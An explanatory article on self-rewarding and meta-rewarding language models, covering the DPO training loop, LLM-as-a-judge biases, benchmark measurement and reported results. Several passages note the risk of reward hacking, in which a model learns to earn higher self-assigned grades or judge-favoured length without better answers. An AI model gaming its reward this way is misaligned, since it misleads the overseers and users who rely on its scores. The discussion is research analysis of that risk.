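# Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding language models

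## What is a self-rewarding language model?

A self-rewarding language model is a large language model that grades its own answers and learns from the grades. Given a prompt, it writes several answers, scores each one, and trains on the preferences that the scores imply, which makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The updated model then repeats the process, writing and grading a new set of answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University, introduced the method under this name. A meta-rewarding model also compares pairs of its own gradings and trains on those comparisons, so its training covers grading as well as answering.

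A round is one cycle in which the model generates answers, judges them and trains on the result. Within a round, the same model can be prompted to act as the actor, which answers, the judge, which grades an answer, or the meta-judge, which compares two gradings. Before the first round, the model usually goes through supervised training on seed data, a modest set of examples that people wrote or ranked. This training does not count as a round.

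### The fixed reward model

The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

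$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the reward, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Once the reward model fits the human choices, developers freeze it and train the language model to produce responses that get high rewards, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

Yuan and colleagues objected that relying on human preferences may limit the model to human performance, whereas "future models require superhuman feedback". They also objected that a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the language model it supervises.

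The second complaint doesn't always apply, because a reward model doesn't have to stay frozen. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training models for mathematics, describes a variant that keeps retraining the reward model on fresh samples from the language model. Those samples need new labels, which in mathematics a rule can supply by checking the final answer. There is no such rule for an open request such as "help me word this letter", so a person or a model has to judge the responses.

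Yuan and colleagues proposed that the model grade its own answers. Grading is itself an instruction-following task, so they hoped that a model that got better at following instructions would also get better at grading, and would then produce better training data for the next round. This has to be tested by experiment, and they expected the effect to level off in realistic settings. The process also still relies on people for its seed data.

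### Preference pairs and the model as judge

Training uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked chosen and the other rejected. In RLHF, a person marks the answers, whereas a self-rewarding model scores several of its own answers and uses the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the pair.

The scoring relies on LLM-as-a-judge, which means prompting a language model to write an evaluation of a text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) distinguished three forms, in which the judge compares two answers, scores a single answer, or grades with a reference solution. They found that GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

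That figure did much to make the practice respectable, but the same study also documented how judges fail. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases when the order of two similar answers was reversed, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 did so in 24%. When the researchers padded answers by restating a list already in them, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. GPT-4 also accepted incorrect mathematical answers in 14 of 20 trials with a plain prompt, in 6 when told to reason step by step, and in 3 when given a reference solution.

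Zheng and colleagues also suspected that judges favour their own writing, but their data were inconclusive. This bias probably matters least for a self-rewarding model, since it writes both answers in each pair. A preference for padded answers or a failure to notice arithmetic errors is more serious, because it affects which of the two answers the model learns to imitate.

### Direct preference optimization

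Yuan and colleagues trained the model on preference pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (usually the model as it stood before preference training). The best possible model under that objective has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this relation for the reward:

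$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that the language model can minimize directly. Let $\Delta(y)$ stand for the log-probability of an answer $y$ under the model in training, minus its log-probability under the reference model. For one pair, with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

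$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big]$$

The quantity $m$ is the margin.

Yuan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 nats relative to the reference model and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so the chosen answer is now about 7 times as probable as before and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The logistic function of 0.5 is about 0.62, and the loss, −log 0.62, is about 0.47. Before training, both values of $\Delta$ are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, so training has lowered the loss on this pair.

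The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' changes in log-probability. If the chosen answer had fallen by 1 nat and the rejected one by 6, the loss would still be 0.47.

The formula also contains nothing about who labelled the pair or whether they were right. If the judge mistakenly labelled the better answer "rejected", the model in the example would have a loss of about 0.97 on the pair, and further training would push it towards the worse answer. Because DPO doesn't depend on the source of the labels, a model's own judgments can replace human ones, but DPO also offers no protection against a bad judge.

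Some self-rewarding systems instead use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model samples a group of answers to each prompt, and a reward source scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, while limiting how much the model can change. Because GRPO uses the group average as its baseline, it doesn't need the second large network that older methods train to estimate expected reward.

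### What came before

Models had supplied training labels for other models, and for themselves, before 2024. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes all these methods as replacing a person's probability of preferring one answer over another with an AI's. The main questions then become how closely the AI's preferences match human judgment and how its biases affect the trained model.

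In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model instead of people to judge harmlessness. They wrote 16 principles in plain language. For each pair of answers, they drew one principle at random and had the model use it to pick the less harmful answer. They trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. They did not train the model that judged harmlessness to be a better judge, and the preference model stayed fixed while the assistant learned.

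The general approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether it produces worse results than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They had an off-the-shelf model label the better response in each pair, then trained a reward model on those labels. On summarization, human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model to a supervised baseline 71% of the time and the RLHF model to the same baseline 73% of the time. When they compared RLAIF and RLHF directly, they preferred each equally often.

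Lee and colleagues also identified a problem with the frozen reward model that they called staleness, which is separate from any limit set by human performance. The reward model is trained on the initial language model's answers, but as training changes how the language model answers, the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. They therefore dropped the reward model and had the off-the-shelf judge score each answer directly during training. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were the same checkpoint, and evaluators preferred the trained model to the baseline 66% of the time.

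This comes close to self-rewarding, and it shows that a model can learn from its own judgment without any update to the judge. But the judge did not get better at grading as the actor learned.

Yuan and colleagues credit the repeated cycle of generating and training to Xu and colleagues, who in 2023 ran DPO in successive passes, each on new answers from the latest model. A fixed external reward model scored the answers. SPIN, which Chen and colleagues published shortly before the self-rewarding paper, uses no reward model. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, a person writes the chosen answer in every pair, and the model's previous iteration generates the rejected one. Every prompt therefore needs a human answer, and the model can learn nothing more from comparing the two once it writes as well as those people did.

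The self-rewarding loop combined pieces of all these. It kept the repeated DPO of Xu and colleagues but took the scores from the model in training, so the judge changed whenever the actor did. Unlike SPIN, it used the model's own best answer as the chosen one, so it did not need a human answer to each new prompt. According to Yuan and colleagues, instruction backtranslation, a way of building training data from web documents, was a partial forerunner because the model already selected its own examples.

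### How researchers measure the gains

Most claims about these models rest on three benchmarks, and a language model does the grading in all of them.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 single instructions | GPT-4 Turbo compares the answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw or length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult user queries | A strong model such as GPT-4 Turbo compares the answer with one by an earlier GPT-4, in both orders | Win rate |
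| MT-Bench | 80 multi-turn questions in 8 categories | GPT-4 grades the answer | Points out of 10 |

A model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is the average probability, over all 805 instructions, that the judge assigns to the model's answer being better than the baseline's. A model identical to the baseline scores 50%. The raw win rate tends to favor longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%.

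They correct for length with a regression that models the judge's verdict as a logistic function of the sum of three terms: which model wrote the answer, how the two answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is for the baseline. After fitting the model, they set the length term to zero and recompute the average. The resulting length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the baseline's scores for concise and detailed answers ran from 41.9% to 51.6%, a much narrower range. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

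Length-controlled win rates still depend partly on length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the required answer length changed. A gain of two or three points on this measure could therefore still come from length. The correction also doesn't account for other habits that sway a judge, such as frequent use of lists.

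The benchmarks also differ in how well they distinguish between models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Arena-Hard, measured the share of pairs among 20 leading models from spring 2024 that each benchmark could separate with confidence. The share was 87.4% for Arena-Hard, 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 22.6% for MT-Bench, so a rise of a few tenths of a point on MT-Bench is weak evidence of improvement on its own.

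Yuan and colleagues acknowledged a further difficulty with self-rewarding models. One language model supplies the reward in training, and a different one with some of the same preferences scores the trained model's answers. If both favor long, well-organized answers, the score can rise from round to round without the answers becoming more useful. Human comparisons and tasks with checkable answers are less prone to this problem, but researchers report them less often.

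## How does the original training loop work, and what did it gain?

Yuan and colleagues built their self-rewarding model on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They used seed data to teach it to answer and to grade, then ran two self-rewarding rounds. Over those two rounds, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.94% to 20.44%, while its scores on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell.

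### The seed data

All the seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote answers to prompts and ranked them. Yuan and colleagues built the 3,200 instruction examples (IFT) from the opening exchanges of English conversations, keeping only the top-ranked answers.

The evaluation examples (EFT) took more work, because Open Assistant contains human rankings of answers but no written gradings. Yuan and colleagues first trained a copy of Llama 2 70B on the 3,200 instruction examples alone. They later compared the self-rewarding models with this supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline. They had the baseline write a justification and a score out of 5 for each human answer, and kept the gradings only where the order of the scores matched the human ranking. They then discarded some examples that scored 4, the most common score, which left 1,630 gradings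 for training and 541 for testing.

One of these gradings is for a reply to "Who are you?" in which the writer admits to being a human pretending to be an assistant. The reply scores 1 out of 5, with one point for relevance and none for the other four criteria.

The first round started from a model trained with supervision on both sets. Learning to grade did not make the model's answers worse. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, it won 30.5% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30.9%.

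### One round, step by step

Each round has five steps:

1. Llama 2-Chat 70B, a separate model that stays fixed throughout, writes new prompts. For each one it sees eight examples, six from the seed data and two from prompts it generated earlier. Filters then remove prompts that closely resemble existing ones or fail checks on keywords and length.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt. It samples its words with some randomness, so the answers differ.
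3. The same model grades each answer three times, writing a brief justification and a score out of 5 each time. The average of the three scores is the answer's reward.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the researchers drop the pair.
5. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, and the updated model begins the next round with new prompts.

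The rubric for step 3 is additive. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering the basics in a useful way. It earns a fourth if it is clear, well organized and written as an AI assistant would write it, and a fifth if it is expert, closely tailored to the question and free of irrelevant material. Yuan and colleagues chose this format after a multiple-choice rubric worked badly.

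None of the five points depends directly on whether the answer is true. A judge could withhold the expertise point for a factual error, but only if it detected the error.

The process also gets some help from another model, Llama 2-Chat, which writes the prompts. Meta had trained it with more than a million human annotations. Llama 2-Chat supplies no answers or grades, though, and the self-rewarding models could probably have written the prompts themselves. When Yuan and colleagues asked them for new prompts in 30 test cases, the models succeeded every time, although the later versions tended to answer the prompts as well.

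The model's own grades determined what it learned, but comparisons by a stronger outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, helped determine when training stopped. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the model's answers to 253 validation prompts with those from the previous checkpoint.

### An example with invented scores

Suppose the new prompt is "Why are the leaves on my tomato plant turning yellow?" The model writes four answers and grades each one three times:

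| Answer | Gradings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: five causes, with a way to tell them apart | 4, 5, 5 | 4.67 |
| B: five causes in a bare list | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| C: overwatering only | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 |
| D: five causes, plus a digression on soil types | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |

Answer A becomes the chosen answer and C the rejected one. The model does not train on B or D. DPO then makes A more probable relative to C.

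Averaging three gradings makes exact ties rarer. A single whole-number score from 0 to 5 has six possible values, while the average of three scores has sixteen. On the first grading alone, A, B and D would tie at 4. If all four answers averaged 4.00, the prompt would produce no training data.

DPO uses only which of the two answers scored higher. A and C differ by two points, but a pair with scores of 4.33 and 4.00 would carry the same weight in training, even though one stray grade could produce a gap that small.

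The two answers in a real pair can differ so little that many readers would struggle to say which is better. Yuan and colleagues show an example from the first round, where the prompt asks for tips on taking better photos with a smartphone. Both answers give the same eight tips, with two in swapped positions. The chosen answer names three editing apps and ends with a short summary, and the rejected answer does neither.

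### Two rounds, not three

The paper describes "three iterations", but its first iteration is the supervised training on seed data, which leaves two rounds.

| Paper's label | Stage | Starts from | Training data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, iteration 1 | Seed training | Llama 2 70B | 3,200 instruction and 1,630 evaluation examples | Supervised |
| M2, iteration 2 | Round 1 | M1 | 3,964 preference pairs | DPO |
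| M3, iteration 3 | Round 2 | M2 | 6,942 preference pairs | DPO |

The second round produced more pairs than the first, but from a smaller share of its prompts. To save time, Yuan and colleagues used only about 5,000 prompts in the first round, compared with about 15,000 in the second. The share of prompts that produced a usable pair therefore fell from about 79% to about 46%. With four answers per prompt and three gradings per answer, the second round took about 60,000 answers and 180,000 gradings to produce 6,942 pairs.

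Yuan and colleagues do not comment on the fall, but more frequent ties would explain it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta, the University of California, Berkeley, and New York University, used the same five-point scale. It reports that ties were common and that scores moved closer to the maximum as training went on.

### What the model gained

Answer quality rose in both rounds on every overall measure that Yuan and colleagues used:

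| Measure | After seed training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Won and lost against the SFT baseline | 30.5% and 30.9% | 49.2% and 14.5% | 62.5% and 9.8% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" also compared successive versions directly on 256 test prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The model after round 1 won 55.5% of comparisons with the seed-trained model and lost 11.7%. The model after round 2 won 47.7% of comparisons with the round 1 model and lost 12.5%. Leaving out ties, the newer model won about four times in five both times, which is far too lopsided to be chance.

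The most informative comparison on AlpacaEval 2 is with Llama 2 70B Chat, because Meta built it from the same base model using its large proprietary collection of human annotations. Llama 2 70B Chat scored 13.87%. The self-rewarding model started from fewer than 5,000 seed examples and passed that score after one round.

These win rates are not adjusted for length, however, and the model's answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues noted that length may have contributed to the higher win rates. The length-controlled win rate did not yet exist when they first published, so their figures don't show how much of the gain came from longer answers rather than better ones.

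The model's MT-Bench score rose 0.47 points from the seed-trained model, or 0.40 from the SFT baseline, which is too small a gain to count for much on that benchmark. Roleplay improved the most, from 7.65 to 8.73, while coding barely moved, from 4.10 to 4.20. On AlpacaEval 2, most instruction categories also improved, but mathematics and logical reasoning did not. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge better. This fits the method, since no round of training gives the model new facts.

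Yuan and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 for all their automatic evaluations, so all three measures reflect its preferences. Their human evaluation was small, covering 50 of the 256 test prompts. Three of the authors compared the SFT baseline's answer with the answer from each of the three self-rewarding models, without knowing which model had written which, and the majority decided each comparison. Each later version had a larger advantage over the baseline, as in the GPT-4 evaluations.

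This makes it unlikely that GPT-4's preferences alone produced the gains. But the judges had a stake in the result, and they could see how long each answer was even with the models' names hidden. A much longer answer could have shown them which model was later, or simply impressed them.

Yuan and colleagues added a third round, which they call the fourth iteration, in the version they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. That round raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 22.97%. The three rounds added 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points, and the authors expected further rounds to stop helping.

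### What it lost

Yuan and colleagues also tested the models on nine standard benchmarks with fixed correct answers. Scores fell on seven of them between the seed-trained model and the model after round 2, with a drop in each round. The table shows four of these seven and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where the score did not change.

| Benchmark (% correct) | Llama 2 70B | SFT baseline | After seed training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
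|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.20 | 76.49 | 78.14 | 74.84 | 72.35 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 25.30 | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 56.80 | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 50.70 | 51.48 | 53.02 | 51.23 | 49.28 |
| MMLU | 68.90 | 69.76 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |

Yuan and colleagues describe performance on most of these benchmarks as "roughly similar" to the baselines, which is fair for some but understates the decline on others. On GSM8K, the final model still beat both Llama 2 and the SFT baseline, so self-rewarding reversed only part of the gain from seed training. On ARC-Easy, it finished almost 8 points below the Llama 2 model they had started with.

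They suggest that their prompts had little to do with the skills these benchmarks test. They also point out that several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, on which they counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Training a model to write good answers doesn't directly improve those probabilities, so a drop in score may exaggerate the loss of ability. This second explanation doesn't cover the results on Natural Questions and GSM8K, where the model has to write out its answer. Other kinds of preference training have produced similar losses, which OpenAI researchers had earlier called an "alignment tax".

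The losses are small compared with the gains on AlpacaEval 2, but they are steady, so a developer running more rounds would want to monitor them.

### Training only on approved answers

Yuan and colleagues also tried a simpler way to use the model's grades. They collected answers that the model had given a perfect 5, added them to the seed data, and ran supervised training on the mixture, without rejected answers or DPO.

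Training on the approved answers did not improve on the SFT baseline. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%, even though there were 11,254 approved answers, almost three times the number of pairs in round 1, and their weight was tuned. Yuan and colleagues tried other configurations and found none that helped.

They do not give a reason, but the mathematics of the two methods suggests one. Suppose the model gives a perfect score to a fraction $a$ of its own answers to some prompt. Supervised training on those answers pushes the model towards its existing distribution with all the other answers removed:

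$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{a} \quad \text{for approved answers, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Even if training reached this target exactly, each approved answer would become only $1/a$ times as probable. Approved answers double in probability if the model approves half of its answers, but rise by only a quarter if it approves 80% of them. A lenient judge therefore changes the actor little, and the grades tended to cluster near the top of the scale.

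DPO has no such limit. In the earlier DPO example, the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 2 nats and the rejected answer's fell by 3, so the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's grew by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148.

The two methods also differ in which parts of an answer they reinforce. In the pair about smartphone photos, the two answers share nearly all their text. Supervised training on the chosen answer would mostly reinforce eight tips that the model already tends to give. Under DPO, the effects on the shared text largely cancel, so training mainly pushes the model towards the differences, which here are the named apps and the closing summary.

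That contrast probably explains why the pairs worked, but it also makes DPO more sensitive to the judge's biases. If the judge tends to give higher scores to answers that end with a summary, DPO will focus on teaching the model to add summaries.

### How large were the gains in later runs?

Yuan and colleagues called their first results preliminary. They had tested one base model with one source of seed data, and they wanted to know how the effect would change with more rounds and with stronger or weaker models. They had not established whether the model could learn to earn high grades without improving its answers (reward hacking). They had not evaluated safety, and their rubric contains no safety criterion.

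Later papers used the same kind of loop as a baseline, which gives some idea of how far the gains carry over. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. After supervised training on the same evaluation data, the researchers ran four rounds, each with 5,000 prompts from the pool that Yuan and colleagues had generated. They sampled seven answers per prompt instead of four and graded each one 11 times instead of three. They also changed how they chose pairs, favoring shorter answers when scores were close.

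The smaller model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 25.10% to 27.12%, 29.77%, 34.59% and finally 35.37%. It gained 10.3 points in four rounds, while the original gained 10.5 in two. Percentage points are a rough way to compare models that start from such different levels, but the odds of winning also grew faster in the original. They rose about 2.3-fold in its two rounds and about 1.6-fold in the smaller model's four.

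Part of the difference may come from length, since the original model's answers grew much longer, while the smaller model's went only from an average of 1,943 characters to 2,005. The smaller model's length-controlled win rate rose from 25.47% to 35.49%, almost as much as its raw win rate. This is better evidence than anything in the original paper that the loop can improve answers, as judged by GPT-4, without making them much longer. The smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had also already been through instruction training, so it may have had less to gain.

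The loop's gains were much smaller on the other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, the score rose from 24.2% to 27.3%, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each figure, so the true improvement could be close to zero. On MT-Bench, the loop did not improve answers to the opening question and typically lowered the score on the follow-up question by more than 0.2 points. In the original experiment, the overall MT-Bench score had risen even though training used only single-turn prompts.

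*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports a less favorable result. Its baseline started from two smaller models that had already been through DPO and used LLM-as-a-judge to build preference pairs over three rounds. Both models had a lower raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after the third round than after the first. Zephyr-7B scored 17.81%, 17.89% and 17.23% after the three rounds, and a version of Llama 3 8B scored 21.31%, 22.42% and 19.78%.

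This experiment differed from the original. The researchers reused one set of prompts in every round, whereas Yuan and colleagues used new ones each time, and the paper suggests that new prompts might have reduced the drop. The starting models were also about a tenth the size of the original's Llama 2 70B. Still, neither the Zephyr nor the Llama 3 run came close to the original's second-round gain of about 5 points.

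## How can a model train its own judging?

In the original loop, every preference pair consists of two answers, so the training doesn't directly reward the model for grading well. Yuan and colleagues hoped that its grading would improve anyway. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, first released in July 2024 and published at the EMNLP conference in 2025, Tianhao Wu and colleagues called this a major limitation. They argued that if the model's grading doesn't improve, training it to answer can quickly stop helping, or it can learn to get higher grades without writing better answers. They therefore had the model compare its own gradings and trained it on those comparisons too.

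The DPO loss shows why a judge that stands still could hold the actor back. Suppose answers of one kind really are better than answers of another, and the judge ranks them correctly in a fraction $p$ of pairs. If all these pairs have the same margin $m$, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$, which gives

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A judge that is right 80% of the time supports a margin of about 1.39. At 60% the margin falls to 0.41, and at 50% the model learns nothing from the pairs about which kind of answer is better.

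The fraction $p$ can fall even if the judge gets no worse, because the comparisons get harder. *J-Zero* (2026), a later system that trains a judge alongside the model it supervises, is based partly on the argument that a strong model rarely writes an obviously bad answer, so progress depends on telling apart answers of similar quality. Over training, its judge's average accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, with most of the gain on hard comparisons.

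### From gradings to a preference pair

The meta-rewarding run had the same starting point and scale as the self-rewarding run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct described earlier. In each round, the model wrote 7 answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded each answer 11 times, producing 35,000 answers and 385,000 gradings. Wu and colleagues chose 11 because more gradings did not improve the correlation with human judgments in early experiments.

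The average grades determined the answer pairs, as before. The new part was a second set of pairs made from the gradings themselves.

For each prompt, the researchers picked the answer whose 11 scores had the highest variance, the one the judge was least certain about. If one answer's scores run from 2 to 5, some of those gradings must be wrong, so the model can learn from comparing them. But this selection finds only inconsistent mistakes. If the model gives a false answer 5 points every time, the variance is zero, so the model will normally compare gradings of some other answer.

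The model then acts as the meta-judge. Its prompt contains the question, the answer, the original five-point rubric and two gradings of that answer. The model explains which grading follows the rubric more accurately and names a winner. It has no reference solution or human rating to check against.

Take answer C from the tomato example, which mentioned overwatering and no other cause. Suppose three of its gradings look like this:

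- Grading P gives 3 points and notes that the answer is useful but incomplete.
- Grading Q gives 4 points and calls the answer well organized.
- Grading R gives 5 points and praises the answer for being thorough.

A good meta-judge should prefer P to R, because the rubric reserves its top points for comprehensive answers. The hope is that the model can spot R's mistake when comparing the two gradings, even though it made that mistake when grading the answer alone.

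Eleven gradings form 55 pairs. The meta-judge compares each pair in both orders because its verdict may depend on which grading comes first. With 5,000 prompts, a round can require up to 550,000 comparisons, so producing training pairs for the judge can take more model calls than producing them for the actor.

### Turning comparisons into ratings

The researchers also weighted each win by position. Let $W_1$ be the number of wins by the grading shown first and $W_2$ the number by the grading shown second. The weights are

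$$\omega_1 = \frac{W_2}{W_1 + W_2}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{W_1}{W_1 + W_2}$$

If the first position wins 60 times and the second 40 times, a first-position win counts for 0.4 and a second-position win for 0.6. Both positions then receive the same total credit, since 60 × 0.4 and 40 × 0.6 both equal 24.

Next, the weighted wins go into a table called the battle matrix. Let $F_{mn}$ be 1 if grading $m$ beats grading $n$ when $m$ appears first, and let $S_{mn}$ be 1 if $m$ beats $n$ when $m$ appears second. Each is 0 otherwise, including when the verdict is a tie or unreadable. The credit that $m$ earns against $n$ is

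$$B_{mn} = \omega_1 F_{mn} + \omega_2 S_{mn}$$

With the weights above, a grading that wins in both orders earns 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and its opponent earns 0. If the meta-judge picks whichever grading comes first both times, each grading earns 0.4, so the comparison is a draw. If the first position won 90% of the time, the weights would give each grading only 0.1 for such a draw, so verdicts that depended on position would have little influence on the result.

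The last step gives each grading an Elo score, a rating of the kind that chess players have. The ratings $\varepsilon$ are the numbers that best account for the credits in the battle matrix:

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with gradings in place of answers. Suppose P beats Q in both orders, Q beats R in both orders, and the meta-judge picks whichever comes first between P and R. With the weights 0.4 and 0.6 and the average rating set to zero, the best fit gives ratings of about 0.91 for P, 0 for Q and about −0.91 for R. P therefore ranks above R even though their direct comparison was a draw.

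The highest-rated grading becomes the chosen response and the lowest-rated becomes the rejected one. DPO treats the two gradings like any other pair of responses. The prompt consists of the judge's instructions, the question and the answer, and training makes the chosen grading more probable relative to the rejected one.

The meta-judge tended to pick longer gradings, which could have made the judge increasingly wordy. Wu and colleagues therefore dropped pairs in which the chosen grading exceeded 1,100 characters in the first round or 1,000 in the second.

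All these steps select among gradings the model has already written, so if all 11 miss the same factual error, the best-rated one does too. No step trains the model directly as a meta-judge, so its skill in that role can change only as a side effect of training it as an actor and a judge.

### Only two rounds of judge training

The experiment had four rounds, but Wu and colleagues used grading pairs only in the first two:

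| Round | Starts from | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model trained on evaluation data | Answers and gradings |
| 2 | Model after round 1 | Answers and gradings |
| 3 | Model after round 2 | Answers only |
| 4 | Model after round 3 | Answers only |

"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" reports that the meta-judge's bias towards one position persisted despite precautions and hindered further improvement in round 3. The last two rounds therefore used ordinary self-rewarding, starting with a judge the meta-judge had helped train. The experiment shows the effect of a short period of judge training, but not whether a model could keep improving its grading this way.

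### Did the answers get better?

Wu and colleagues compared the result with the self-rewarding baseline, which trained only on answer pairs. The meta-rewarding model finished ahead on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: meta-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: self-rewarding | Arena-Hard: meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard: self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
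| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92% | 22.92% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| After evaluation data | 25.47% | 25.47% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| After round 1 | 27.85% | 26.93% | 25.1% | 23.2% |
| After round 2 | 32.66% | 30.38% | 27.4% | 26.3% |
| After round 3 | 35.45% | 34.87% | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| After round 4 | 39.44% | 35.49% | 29.1% | 27.3% |

On AlpacaEval 2, the meta-rewarding model gained 13.97 points over its four rounds. The baseline, which was not trained on gradings, gained 10.02 points, or about 70% as much. Based on this comparison, the meta-judge accounts for at most the difference of about 4 points.

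The main reported increase, from 22.92% to 39.44%, includes a gain from the supervised training before the first round. The starting score is also uncertain, because the researchers got 24.57% when they ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct themselves. They suspected that a different prompt template caused the discrepancy. Relative to their own score, the supervised training added less than a point.

The two models' scores were close for most of the experiment. The meta-rewarding model led by 0.92 points after round 1, 2.28 after round 2 and only 0.58 after round 3. With 805 instructions, a raw win rate near 39% has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points, so gaps this small could be noise. The 3.95-point lead after round 4 is more substantial, but the researchers gave no confidence intervals for AlpacaEval 2.

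Oddly, the largest lead appeared two rounds after judge training had stopped. A better judge could still have helped in those rounds by labeling answer pairs more accurately. This would fit the hypothesis, since the baseline gained only 0.62 points in round 4, perhaps because its judge's labels were no longer useful for training.

But the two runs differed in other ways. The meta-rewarding run used the rule favoring shorter answers from round 2 onward, while the baseline used a weaker version only in round 4. The researchers also stopped training the two models at different points in the first two rounds. When they strengthened the length rule in the baseline's fourth round, its score rose only to 35.83%, so the weaker setting alone doesn't explain the gap. They did not report a baseline with the same settings as the meta-rewarding run in every round.

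Arena-Hard gives weaker support. The meta-rewarding model's score rose from 20.6% to 29.1%, but 3.6 points of that gain came from the evaluation data before the first round. Its final 95% confidence interval (26.8% to 31.2%) overlaps heavily with the baseline's (25.3% to 29.5%), and the baseline was ahead after round 3. The final score is more clearly above the 24.2% at which the rounds began. This is good evidence that the whole procedure improved answers to difficult questions, but it doesn't establish that the meta-judge was responsible.

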